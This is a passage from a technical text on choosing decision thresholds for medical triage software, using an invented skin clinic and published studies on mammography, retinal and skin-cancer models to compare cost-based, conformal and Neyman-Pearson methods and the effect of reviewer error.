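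A cap on referring the dangerous class can make the system less safe. In the invented clinic, the cost-based thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75 refer 156 of the 250 melanomas, or 62%. Under a 10% cap, the system would have to clear or flag at least 225 melanomas without review. Neither of BA2's caps limits how many melanomas the system clears. A clinic would do better to cap the share of *benign* lesions referred, which controls the workload, and to set a separate maximum for the share of melanomas cleared. If no pair of thresholds satisfies both limits, the clinic needs more reviewers or a better model.

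*MOBA* (Guan, 2019) offers several pairs of thresholds instead of one. The method keeps the two caps and searches for pairs that minimise missed disease and false alarms together. It keeps a pair only if no other pair reduces one kind of error without increasing the other. In Guan's experiments, the search maintained 20 candidate pairs through 100 rounds of selection and random variation. A clinic can pick one of the remaining pairs, or calculate which has the lowest cost if it later agrees on costs.

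Seeing the alternatives could help a committee that can't agree on a number in advance. It is less clear whether MOBA lowers costs. On diabetes records from 768 patients, Guan compared MOBA with a cost-based method under 1,000 random sets of costs, in which a missed case was on average twice as costly as a false alarm. MOBA had the lower cost in 524 sets and the higher cost in 439. MOBA also measures missed disease by the retained miss rate, so a pair that looks good in its list may not be the one that leads to the fewest patients with the disease being sent home.

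### Choosing a threshold for mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, to score 114,229 mammograms from a single US centre. They simulated clearing every mammogram that scored at or below a threshold and counted the cancers this would miss. Because they had the radiologists' original decisions, they could separate the cancers that radiologists had caught from those that radiologists had also missed.

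| Mirai threshold | Mammograms cleared | Cancers cleared | Cleared cancers that radiologists had caught | Extra readings per caught cancer kept, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | – |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 323 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 507 |
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 1,066 |

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a common formula that picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but the formula gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity. Because the data contain 131 healthy mammograms for every one with cancer, this treats finding one cancer as worth 131 unnecessary readings. A service willing to do more unnecessary readings than that to find one more cancer should choose a lower threshold.

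Their other threshold, 0.05, is meant to keep the total number of missed cancers from rising. The software would miss 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. But radiologists would have fewer mammograms to read, with a higher proportion of cancers among them, and might notice some that they had previously missed. They had missed 129 cancers that scored above the threshold. If they caught 30% of these, they would find about 39, more than the 30 lost.

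Bernstein and colleagues make clear that the 30% is hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on it. If radiologists caught only 10% of the cancers they had missed, the threshold would need to be 0.03, and the software could clear 21% of mammograms. If they caught 70%, the threshold could be 0.09, and the software could clear 53%. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the real figure in an experiment where radiologists read mammograms with and without the software. Even if the total number of missed cancers doesn't rise, some women whose cancers radiologists would have caught go home undiagnosed, while other women benefit.

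Without that improvement in reading, the threshold of 0.05 looks worse. It avoids 2,444 false alarms but misses 30 more cancers, or 81 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. This is a bad exchange by Fan and colleagues' ratio of 162. Only the threshold of 0.02 in the table meets that ratio, avoiding 593 false alarms for two missed cancers. However, the ratio ignores the value of radiologists' time, and two cancers are too few for a reliable estimate. Bernstein and colleagues object that such ratios are hard to define and justify. Every threshold in their own table still implies one, but the table lets a hospital see the numbers of cancers and readings before deciding.

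### Targets that fail to protect patients

Software can meet a recall target for all skin cancers combined while missing many melanomas, the most dangerous type. Suppose the invented clinic also sees 1,750 basal cell carcinomas and requires 95% recall across all 2,000 cancers. The software can then miss 100 cancers and still meet the target. All 100 could be among the 250 melanomas, which would make recall for melanoma 60%. DermaSensor's pooled recall of 94% is slightly lower than its 96% for melanoma, but a buyer could not know that from the pooled figure. The FDA's panel advised separate thresholds for melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

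Software can also reach a high recall by referring nearly everybody. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that one melanoma device left the market because its specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies. Nevisense, which measures the electrical properties of skin, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34%. DermaSensor's specificity was 23%, so it classified about three quarters of low-risk lesions as suspicious. Doctors use Nevisense on lesions that already worry them, so a clinic that photographs ordinary moles might see fewer false alarms. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, Mirai could have cleared only about 10% of mammograms with a 99% target. A recall target therefore needs separate limits on referrals and flags, so that the clinic can anticipate the workload before it buys the software.

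If a recall target counts only the cases the model decides itself, a developer can meet it without reducing the number of missed melanomas. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75, the invented clinic's software clears 14 melanomas and flags 80, so its recall on these 94 is 85%. A developer could raise that figure by making the software flag every lesion it now refers. The software would then decide all 250 melanomas and flag 236 of them, a recall of 94.4%. The same 14 patients would still go home with a melanoma, and the number of patients sent for a needless urgent biopsy would rise from 20 to 2,764.

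## Fixing the threshold on a limited sample

Once the clinic has a recall target, it must use a sample of labelled cases to find thresholds that meet it. Even a large archive may contain few cases that can be used to measure recall. Of 10,000 photographs from the invented clinic, 250 show melanomas. The other 9,750 help to predict the workload, but they can't be used to estimate how many melanomas the software would clear.

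### How many melanomas a test needs

Suppose the software clears none of the melanomas in a test. If its true recall were 95%, the probability of no misses among *n* melanomas would be 0.95ⁿ. For 20 melanomas this is 36%, so a test of 20 with no misses is weak evidence that recall is at least 95%. The probability falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so a test with no misses must include at least 59 melanomas to show, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 95%. At a prevalence of 2.5%, the clinic would have to photograph about 2,360 lesions to collect that many.

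| Recall to show | Melanomas needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These counts use a one-sided confidence limit. The clinic's target is slightly stricter because it requires the whole two-sided 95% interval for the miss rate to lie below 5%. Meeting it takes 72 melanomas with no misses.

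Collecting only the minimum is risky because software with a true recall of 99% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 melanomas and failing the test. With 208 melanomas, the clinic could allow up to five misses, and the same software would pass 98% of the time.

The clinic needs a separate count of melanomas for each claim it makes. To show 95% recall for patients with black or brown skin, for example, it needs at least 59 melanomas from those patients. Three photographs of one melanoma count as one, because the software will probably get all three right or all three wrong.

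A small test can leave a model's recall very uncertain, even when its accuracy is high. *MultiRetNet* (Islam, Deo and colleagues, 2026) combined a photograph of the retina with a cross-sectional scan of the same eye. One of the model's tasks was to detect diabetic macular oedema, a sight-threatening swelling at the centre of the retina. In a test on 85 eyes, 12 of them with oedema, it found 10 of the 12 cases and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy was 97.6%, but finding 10 of 12 cases shows only that recall is at least 56%.

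A lower threshold would have done better on these eyes. The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.999, so a diseased eye scored higher than a healthy one in 99.9% of possible pairs. Only about one of the 12 × 73 = 876 pairs was in the wrong order, so a threshold low enough to find all 12 diseased eyes would have caused about one false alarm. But finding all 12 would show with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 78%, because a model with 78% recall would find all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the developer chose the threshold before seeing the 12 eyes.

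The 425 eyes in the full dataset came from 222 patients, and a patient's two eyes often have the same disease, so 12 eyes provide less evidence than 12 patients would. About 47 of the 425 eyes had oedema. Detecting all 47 would show only that a model's recall was at least 94%, so this dataset could not establish a recall of 95% for any model.

### Two thresholds from the same 100 melanomas

Suppose the clinic has a sample for setting the threshold that includes 100 melanomas, and the software may clear at most 5% of melanomas. The developer ranks the 100 by the model's melanoma probability and must decide which of the lowest scores to use as the lower threshold. The software will then clear every lesion that scores below it.

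Class-conditional conformal prediction sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among the 100 melanomas in the sample. If the next melanoma comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the *k*th-lowest score is *k*/101. This is 4.95% for the fifth-lowest score and 5.94% for the sixth-lowest, which is above the 5% limit.

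The 4.95% is an average over all the samples the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic has only one. If the five lowest scores in that sample happen to be high, the software clears more than 5% of melanomas for as long as the clinic keeps the threshold.

Tong, Feng and Li published a method in 2018, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, that limits the chance of this happening. Consider the 5% of all melanomas, inside and outside the sample, that get the lowest scores. If only one of the 100 sampled melanomas belongs to this group, the second-lowest sampled score lies above the whole group, and a threshold there clears more than 5%. The same is true if none of them belongs to it. Each sampled melanoma has a 5% chance of belonging to the group, so the binomial distribution gives the probability of failure:

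P(0) + P(1) = 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037.

A threshold at the third-lowest score also fails when exactly two sampled melanomas belong to the group. This adds 0.081 to the probability of failure, bringing it to 0.118. If the clinic wants the limit to hold with 95% probability, it must use the second-lowest score as the threshold.

| Lower threshold at | Average share of melanomas cleared | Chance that the true share exceeds 5% |
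|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Second-lowest | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Third-lowest | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Fourth-lowest | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| Fifth-lowest | 5.0% | 43.6% |

The conformal threshold thus has a 44% chance of breaking the 5% limit. In one sample out of 20, it clears more than 8.9% of melanomas. The Neyman-Pearson threshold causes extra referrals, because it clears only 2% of melanomas on average when the limit allows 5%. The two thresholds are closer together when the sample is larger. With 1,000 melanomas, the conformal method takes the 50th-lowest score and the Neyman-Pearson method takes the 39th-lowest.

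The methods also differ in the smallest sample they can use. For a 5% limit, conformal prediction needs 19 melanomas, because a new melanoma then has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all of them. The Neyman-Pearson method needs 59, for the same reason that a test without misses does. If the sample has fewer melanomas than the method needs, even the lowest melanoma score is too risky as a threshold, and the software should clear nothing.

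In the invented clinic, 14 of the 250 melanomas (5.6%) are among the 7,000 lesions with a probability of 0.002, so under a 5% limit the software should not clear this group. A developer who has only a sample of 100 melanomas does not know the true percentage, and would clear the group in about a third of samples using the conformal method and in about 2% using the Neyman-Pearson method.

A manufacturer that sets a separate threshold at each of several hundred hospitals could reasonably use the conformal method, because the average miss rate across hospitals would stay within the limit. A single hospital that has promised its patients a miss rate below 5% needs the Neyman-Pearson method.

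Both guarantees hold however common melanoma is, because both thresholds come from melanomas alone, but they require future melanomas to resemble the sampled ones. If patients start arriving with earlier and fainter melanomas, neither guarantee holds, so the clinic has to keep checking a sample of cleared cases.

### Why the training cases cannot set the threshold

Both methods require melanomas held out from training. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, measured what happens when a developer fits the model and the threshold on the same patients. In one simulation, Huang combined three blood markers into a single score. Huang chose the markers' weights and the threshold together to maximize specificity at 95% sensitivity on 100 cancer cases and 100 controls. On new patients, sensitivity averaged 91.9%. When Huang added three useless markers, the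 average fell to 89.4%.

Sensitivity drops on new cancers because the search favours weights that happen to give these 100 cancers high scores. With more markers, the search has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. A neural network has far more than six weights, so its scores for its own training cases are an even less reliable basis for a threshold.

Huang proposes a correction for studies too small to set cases aside. The method repeatedly splits the data in half, compares the threshold fitted on one half with the threshold the other half would need, and shifts the final threshold to account for the difference. With three markers and 100 cancers, the correction raised average sensitivity to 94.2% and lowered specificity from 52.7% to 45.3%. Specificity had been higher before the correction partly because the classifier was missing its sensitivity target.

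The correction cannot make up for a lack of cases. Huang applied it to 64 women with breast cancer and 52 without. Estimated sensitivity was 95%, but its lower 95% confidence limit was 88.4%, and specificity was only 37.6%. The theory also covers only weighted sums of markers, and its guarantees are approximate in small samples, so a developer of image software still needs a separate sample to set the threshold.

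### One pooled quantile or one for each class

In conformal prediction, the software outputs a set of plausible diagnoses for each patient. Most uses pool the classes, so the method ensures that the set includes the true diagnosis in, say, 90% of cases across all diagnoses combined. The software acts on the diagnosis if the set contains only one, and refers the patient if it contains both or neither. Papers on the method call the 90% "coverage", but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with a separate quantity also called coverage, the share of cases that a model decides itself.

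To build the sets, the developer takes each labelled case and computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. The cut-off is set so that 90% of cases score at or below it. In the invented clinic it is 0.08, so a set includes melanoma only if the melanoma probability is at least 0.92, which no lesion reaches. The sets include the true class for 9,590 of the 10,000 lesions, above the 90% target, but for none of the 250 melanomas. The software clears 9,700 lesions, including 110 melanomas, as it did with the uniform threshold of 0.90.

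Class-conditional conformal prediction computes one threshold from the melanomas and another from the benign lesions. With a 90% target for melanomas, the lower threshold becomes 0.02, and the software clears only the 7,000 lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.002. For the upper threshold, a 90% target for benign lesions lets the software flag up to a tenth of them. In this clinic it would flag all 1,000 lesions with a probability of 0.08 or more, of which 804 are benign. The clinic should therefore choose the two targets separately.

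*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared the two approaches on 15 tabular datasets, on topics from credit card fraud to oil spills. It used seven types of model, three ways of calibrating probabilities and ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs, all with a 90% target.

| Method | Rare-class inclusion rate | Cases referred |
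|---|---|---|
| One pooled quantile | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| One quantile per class | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| One quantile per class, cost-controlled version | 97.7% | 71.9% |

Using class-specific quantiles instead of a pooled quantile raised the rare-class inclusion rate by 61.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 58.2 to 65.2). The lowest rate with a pooled quantile was 0.8%, for truck component failures, which made up 1.7% of the records. Class-specific quantiles raised the inclusion rate for these failures to 89.8%.

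They also tripled the average number of referrals, so the benefit depends on what a review costs. Singh and colleagues calculate a break-even review cost by taking the saving from fewer errors, compared with a single cost-based threshold with no referrals, and dividing it by the share of cases referred. With a false alarm costing 1, they report that the break-even cost rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rises from 5 to 50.

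The reported cost figures are too inconsistent to rely on. The summary table gives the cost-controlled version a mean cost of 0.021 per case. With 71.9% of cases referred, this is possible only if a review costs less than 0.03, so the table appears to leave out the cost of reviews. If it does, the break-even cost of a review is (0.340 − 0.021)/0.719, or about 0.44, when a miss costs 10. That is roughly half the lowest value reported, which was for a miss costing only 5. The single threshold's mean cost is also inconsistent, at 0.340 in the table and 0.510 in the text. Review costs cannot explain this difference because the single threshold refers no cases. In the invented clinic, a review costs a quarter as much as a needless biopsy, so referral would be worthwhile by either break-even figure.

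Three of the 15 datasets are medical, covering hospital readmission of patients with diabetes, calcifications on mammograms and thyroid disease. Singh and colleagues discuss only the readmission data separately. On that data, the cost-controlled version had an inclusion rate of 94.9% and referred 24.1% of cases. Predicting readmission within 30 days concerns care rather than diagnosis, so this is indirect evidence for a clinic that wants to detect melanoma.

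The mammography data have the same problem of sample size. Only 2.3% of the 11,183 records are malignant, so a fifth of the records would contain about 51 malignant cases, too few for a Neyman-Pearson threshold with a 5% limit. Singh and colleagues warn that class-specific quantiles become unstable when a class has few cases. They advise smoothing the scores or grouping similar classes if there are fewer than 50 cases.

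### Limiting both kinds of error

A lower threshold that protects patients with melanoma does not limit needless biopsies. Rava and Gang ran simulations with two heavily overlapping classes and a 10% limit on errors. The umbrella algorithm, which never refers cases, controlled the error it was designed for, but the other error exceeded 10% in all 5,000 runs. If the software can refer cases, a developer can limit both errors and accept however many referrals that requires.

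Rava and Gang's method works as follows.

1. Take labelled cases that the model did not see in training. For every possible pair of thresholds, count how many cases of each class the software would decide and how many of those it would get wrong.
2. Keep a pair only if both counts give strong enough evidence that the true error rates are within their limits. The test allows for the fact that the developer is trying many pairs. By their formula, 105 decided melanomas without a miss are enough for a 5% limit.
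3. From the pairs that remain, take the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold. Rava and Gang prove that this combination also passes the test (if the two thresholds cross, the software decides every case).

Both limits then hold at the same time with a probability of at least 95%. In simulations with 500 cases per class for setting the thresholds, 10% limits and moderate overlap, the method referred 42.2% of cases. A developer who knew the true distributions would have needed to refer only 19.4%; the difference comes from working with a sample. At every degree of overlap tested, the method broke a limit in at most 0.5% of runs. A competing method, which required only that the *observed* error rates meet the limits, referred fewer cases but broke a limit in 50% to 77% of runs.

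These limits apply to the retained miss rate and its counterpart for benign cases, which both exclude referred patients. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, instead limit errors as a share of *all* patients in each class, which for melanoma is the cleared-miss rate. Their method learns one region of cases that could be melanoma and another of cases that could be benign. Each region must contain all but a small share of its own class, and the software refers any case that falls into both.

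Whether a system passes can depend on the denominator. With the cost-based thresholds, the invented clinic's software has a cleared-miss rate of 5.6% and a retained miss rate of 14.9%, so it would meet a 6% limit calculated over all melanomas but fail one calculated over decided melanomas. The developer could get the software to pass the second test by having it flag more lesions, but this would not help any of the 14 patients whose melanomas it clears.

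Kalan and colleagues tested their method on 310 patients with and without disorders of the spine, with error limits of 5% in each class. Over ten random splits, two versions of their method referred 26% and 31% of patients on average, compared with 35% for an older method. The error rate among patients with a disorder averaged 5.2% to 5.4%, slightly above the limit. Their main guarantee allows errors to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. Each test set had about 63 patients with a disorder, so each error added about 1.6 percentage points to the rate. A clinic that needs a firm limit should use such a method to train the model and then fix the lower threshold with the binomial calculation on fresh cases.

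### A mammography threshold set on 30 cancers

In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to clear mammograms without a radiologist, which they call dismissal. At the start of each pass through the training data, the program finds the highest threshold at which cancer images make up no more than 1% of dismissed images, with a margin for chance. It then penalises the model for every cancer image that scores below this threshold or just above it.

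They used 5,997 examinations from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them with cancer. They also used 11,913 examinations from the United States and Australia in the RSNA collection, 486 of them with cancer. After training, they set aside 20% of each dataset to find thresholds for recall targets of 98% and 95%, and evaluated those thresholds on the other 80%. They also trained a model on RSNA and tested it in Newfoundland, resetting the threshold on local cases.

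For each threshold, Shafie and colleagues report the share of examinations dismissed and a 99% Clopper-Pearson upper bound (an exact binomial limit) on the share of dismissed examinations in which cancer was present. They report a dismissal rate only where the model met its recall target on the evaluation cases, and they do not tabulate the recall. But the number of missed cancers can be calculated from the dismissal rate and the bound, and the last three columns of the table use this calculation.

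| Test data | Recall target | Dismissed | 99% bound | Cancers dismissed | Recall achieved | Lower 95% limit for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | 98% | 19.7% | 0.70% | 1 of 119 | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| Newfoundland | 95% | 21.7% | 0.81% | 2 of 119 | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| RSNA | 98% | 14.3% | 1.06% | 6 of 389 | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| RSNA | 95% | 19.7% | 1.28% | 13 of 389 | 96.7% | 94.7% |
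| Newfoundland, RSNA model | 98% | 13.0% | 1.06% | 1 of 119 | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| Newfoundland, RSNA model | 95% | 19.9% | 1.37% | 5 of 119 | 95.8% | 91.4% |

The model met its recall target on the evaluation cases in all six tests, but none of the tests included enough cancers to show with 95% confidence that its true recall meets the target.

The 99% bound does not fill this gap because, as Shafie and colleagues acknowledge, it limits residual prevalence and not the share of cancers missed. In the first row, the model dismissed 947 examinations. If 0.70% of them had cancer, the model missed six or seven of the 119 cancers, which is more than 5%, while a 98% target allows only 2%. The bound is also easier to meet where cancer is rarer. In the US data that Bernstein and colleagues used for Mirai, 0.76% of mammograms had cancer, so a hospital could have dismissed them all unread and stayed below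 the 1.06% bound.

Shafie and colleagues set their thresholds on the 20% subset from Newfoundland, which contained only 30 cancers. Missing one of 30 gives a recall of 96.7%, so reaching 98% in the subset required missing none, which puts the threshold at the lowest-scoring cancer. By the conformal calculation, such a threshold misses 1 in 31 new cancers on average, for a recall of 96.8%, and has only a 45% chance of a true recall of 98% or more. The 95% target allows one miss in the subset, so the threshold sits at the second-lowest score, and recall averages 93.5%. Their thresholds did better than this on the evaluation cases, but another hospital that repeated the procedure with 30 cancers should expect to fall short of its target more often than not.

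The same dependence on single cases weakens the comparison between training methods. With a 98% target, the model dismissed 19.7% of the Newfoundland examinations when the threshold was updated during training and 15.5% when it stayed fixed. Each figure depends on the score of one cancer out of 30. On RSNA, the figures were 14.3% and 9.9%, from a subset with 97 cancers where the threshold was the second-lowest score. The gains on both datasets are some evidence that updating the threshold helps, but Shafie and colleagues did not repeat the random split to measure how much the results vary.

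When training and evaluation used the same dataset, the scores came from five models, each trained on a different part of the data. Shafie and colleagues pooled the scores and chose one threshold for all of them. A hospital would install a single model, whose scores might run higher or lower than the pooled scores. The test of the RSNA model in Newfoundland avoids this problem and is closer to what a hospital would do, but its threshold also depends on 30 local cancers.

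A developer needs 149 cancers just to set a threshold that has a 95% probability of achieving at least 98% recall. That would use every cancer in the Newfoundland dataset. With 30 cancers, setting the threshold at the lowest score among them ensures a recall of only 90% with the same probability.

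## Testing the model together with its reviewers

The lower threshold limits how many melanomas the software clears. Most of the others go to a dermatologist, who can also miss them. In the invented clinic, the cost-based thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75 clear 14 of the 250 melanomas, flag 80 and refer 156. System recall is 94.4% if the dermatologists recognise all 156. If they miss 10%, they send home about 16 patients with melanoma, more than the software does, and system recall drops to 88.2%.

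To keep system recall at 90%, the dermatologists could miss no more than 11 of the 156, or 7%. The clinic would struggle to prove that they meet this standard. If they missed 16 of the 156 in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from 6% to 16%, and system recall could be between 84% and 91%.

### Thresholds for reviewers who make mistakes

The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75 assume a perfect reviewer. Let *e*₁ be the share of melanomas that reviewers miss and *e*₀ the share of benign lesions that they send for a needless biopsy. Referring a lesion with melanoma probability *p* then has an expected cost of

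*c* + *p* × *e*₁ × C_FN + (1 − *p*) × *e*₀ × C_FP.

Clearing the lesion still costs *p* × C_FN. The lower threshold is the probability at which the two costs are equal:

lower threshold = (*c* + *e*₀ × C_FP) / (C_FN × (1 − *e*₁) + *e*₀ × C_FP).

This is Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold, with the reviewer in place of the test. With the clinic's costs (C_FN = 100, C_FP = 4, *c* = 1), the threshold rises from 0.010 to 1/90, or 0.011, if reviewers miss 10% of melanomas and raise no false alarms. If they also raise false alarms on 10% of benign lesions, it rises to 1.4/90.4, or 0.015.

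The upper threshold changes far more. Setting the cost of referral equal to the cost of flagging gives

upper threshold = (C_FP × (1 − *e*₀) − *c*) / (C_FP × (1 − *e*₀) + C_FN × *e*₁).

If the reviewer misses 10% of melanomas and raises no false alarms, the melanoma probability above which the software should skip the review and flag a lesion for an urgent appointment falls from 0.75 to 0.21. A missed melanoma costs 25 times as much as a needless biopsy, so even a small chance that the reviewer will miss one is a good reason to skip the review. The software should now also flag the 200 lesions with a probability of 0.30. This raises system recall from 88.2% to 90.6% and needless biopsies from 20 to 160, and reduces the total cost from 5,940 to 5,700.

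HealthDay's *AI Achieves Comparable Melanoma Diagnostics to Dermatologists* (2026) gives a lower estimate of reviewers' accuracy. It reports a meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 patients, in which dermatologists had a pooled sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2% for melanoma. The last row of the table uses these figures.

| Melanomas missed by reviewers | False alarms on benign lesions | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | System recall at 0.01 and 0.75 | System recall at the revised thresholds |
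|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.010 | 0.75 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.011 | 0.21 | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.015 | 0.19 | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| 21.4% | 24.8% | 0.025 | 0.08 | 81.0% | 73.6% |

In the last row, the revised thresholds reduce system recall. The lower threshold rises above 0.02, so the software clears another 2,000 lesions without review, 40 of them melanomas. Dermatologists with these error rates would find about 31 of the 40 but would also order nearly 500 needless biopsies, so by the clinic's costs the reviews would not be worth doing. A clinic with a recall target, however, could not accept this loss of recall and would need better reviewers, or two for each lesion.

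Those pooled error rates may be too high for a real clinic. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, partly because they included only lesions that already looked suspicious and forced a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy also rose with experience in a test of 652 physicians described in HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026). Physicians with less than three years of experience classified 68.2% of cases correctly, compared with 74.2% for those with more than ten years.

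The error rates in the formulas must also count the right kind of error, and for the threshold a miss is a patient whom the reviewer sends home. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England. They report a sensitivity of 88.5% for dermatologists, based on the first diagnosis written on the biopsy request. But the dermatologists had been worried enough to request a biopsy for every one of these lesions. A dermatologist who writes "benign" first on the form but still orders the biopsy has not sent the patient home, so the threshold should not count this as a miss.

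### Accuracy on the cases that reviewers see

A reviewer's average accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on referred cases, which exclude the lesions that are easy for the software. Suppose the clinic's dermatologists would miss 1% of the 80 melanomas that the software flags and 15% of the 156 that it refers. They would miss about 10% in a test on all 236. But the clinic relies on them only for the 156, so system recall would be 85.0%, not the 88.2% expected if they missed 10% of referred melanomas.

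Disease is also more common among referred cases. Melanomas make up 2.5% of all lesions in the clinic, 5.4% of those referred under the cost-based rule and 47% of those referred under the uniform threshold of 0.90. If reviewers miss 10% of melanomas and raise false alarms on 10% of benign lesions, 19% of their alarms are correct when they see every lesion and 34% when they see only those referred under the cost-based rule. Reviewers' error rates may also change, because a reader who finds cancer more often may become more suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues' threshold of 0.05 for mammograms depended on such an improvement, but they had no measurement of it.

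The number of referrals can also affect accuracy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how software affects physicians' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Replacing the uniform threshold of 0.90 with the cost-based rule raises the clinic's reviews from 300 to 2,900, so a miss rate measured at the smaller workload may not hold at the larger one.

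A reviewer who checks the software's decisions may become very cautious. NIHR ARC KSS, a health-research partnership in south-east England, evaluated DERM in a pathway where consultant dermatologists checked every case that the software proposed to discharge. The consultants overturned 754 of the proposed discharges (36%), and seven of those patients had cancer. The hospitals' own dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754. The example above used a reviewer false-alarm rate of 10%, which would have been far too low for this service.

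The software's output can also influence the reviewer. Suppose a dermatologist opens a referred case and sees the label "benign, 92%". The clinic needs an independent opinion because of the remaining 8% chance that the lesion isn't benign, and the label may discourage one. Researchers call this automation bias. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the software gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and in which physicians with training in AI still followed wrong advice. He treats these results as preliminary because each comes from a single study or a weak design.

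At Earnshaw and colleagues' hospital, DERM named the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, and the dermatologists for 61.6%. DERM's low rate is partly deliberate, because it reports the most severe plausible type and so will often give a harmless lesion the wrong name. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing dermatologists only a broad category: malignant, premalignant or benign.

Hiding the output altogether could sacrifice benefits. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez also cites a before-and-after study of doctors who had routinely used such software, in which their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A clinic can test whether seeing the output helps its own reviewers by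 hiding it for a random half of the referred cases and comparing the misses. It should repeat the comparison later, in case the reviewers' habits change.

### Referring cases to whoever is likelier to be right

The formulas above use one miss rate for all referred lesions, but reviewers may miss some kinds of melanoma much more often than others. Suppose two lesions each have an 8% chance of being melanoma, but dermatologists miss 5% of melanomas that look like the first and 60% of those that look like the second, perhaps because the latter lack pigment. If the dermatologists raise no false alarms, the expected cost of referral is 1.4 for the first lesion and 5.8 for the second. The expected cost of flagging is 3.68 for either lesion, so the software should refer the first and flag the second.

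A system can learn such differences from examples of reviewers' decisions, an approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced an influential method that uses a network with one output for each diagnosis and another for "refer". The developer trains it on cases with both a true diagnosis and a human's answer. They proved that, with enough data, training produces a rule that refers a case whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) published CoDoC, which leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It compares the model's scores with clinicians' past decisions and the true diagnoses to learn the score ranges in which clinicians do better than the model. They tested it on archived mammograms and chest X-rays.

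Giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right has the same weakness as the uniform threshold, because it treats all errors as equal. Suppose the clinic's dermatologists are right about 90% of lesions in every group. The model is right about 99.8%, 98% and 92% of lesions in the three lowest-risk groups, so it keeps and clears those, and only the groups with risks of 0.30 and 0.80 are referred. The uniform threshold of 0.90 divides the cases in the same way, so the software again clears 110 of the 250 melanomas. If the dermatologists miss 10% of the 140 they review, system recall is only 50.4%.

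The developer can avoid this by training the system to minimise expected cost instead of the number of errors. Suppose a lesion has a 0.08 probability of being malignant. Clearing it has an expected cost of 8, flagging it 3.68, and referring it to a dermatologist with 10% false-negative and false-positive rates about 2.2. The system therefore refers the lesion, even though the model is right more often than the dermatologist.

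A simpler approach keeps an ordinary confidence score and uses reviewers' answers only to choose the threshold. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) did this for ovarian tumours in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They used 17,119 ultrasound images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. The images were assessed by 66 doctors, with an average of 14 doctors per examination. For each possible threshold, the researchers combined the model's answers on the cases it kept with the doctors' answers on the rest, and calculated the whole system's errors.

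The model and the doctors together did better than either alone. Their combined performance improved as the model referred more cases, but only up to a certain number, and then it got worse. Once the model has referred the cases that doctors handle better, any further referrals are cases it would handle better itself. An ordinary risk-coverage curve cannot show this turning point because it leaves out the doctors' errors.

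When Konuk and colleagues applied the system to hospitals that had supplied no training data, the threshold that worked best at the original hospitals referred too few cases to doctors. They recommend choosing the threshold again with a small set of local cases and local doctors' answers to them. A peer reviewer objected that the method requires a human answer for every test case, which few studies have. A clinic that uses the method must pay dermatologists to read some lesions that the software would otherwise clear.

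### Skin-cancer pathways

Simulations with archived answers leave out much of what happens in a clinic, including poor photographs, patients who refuse and delayed appointments. Studies of whole pathways include these, but most studies of DERM have had a dermatologist review the discharges the software proposed.

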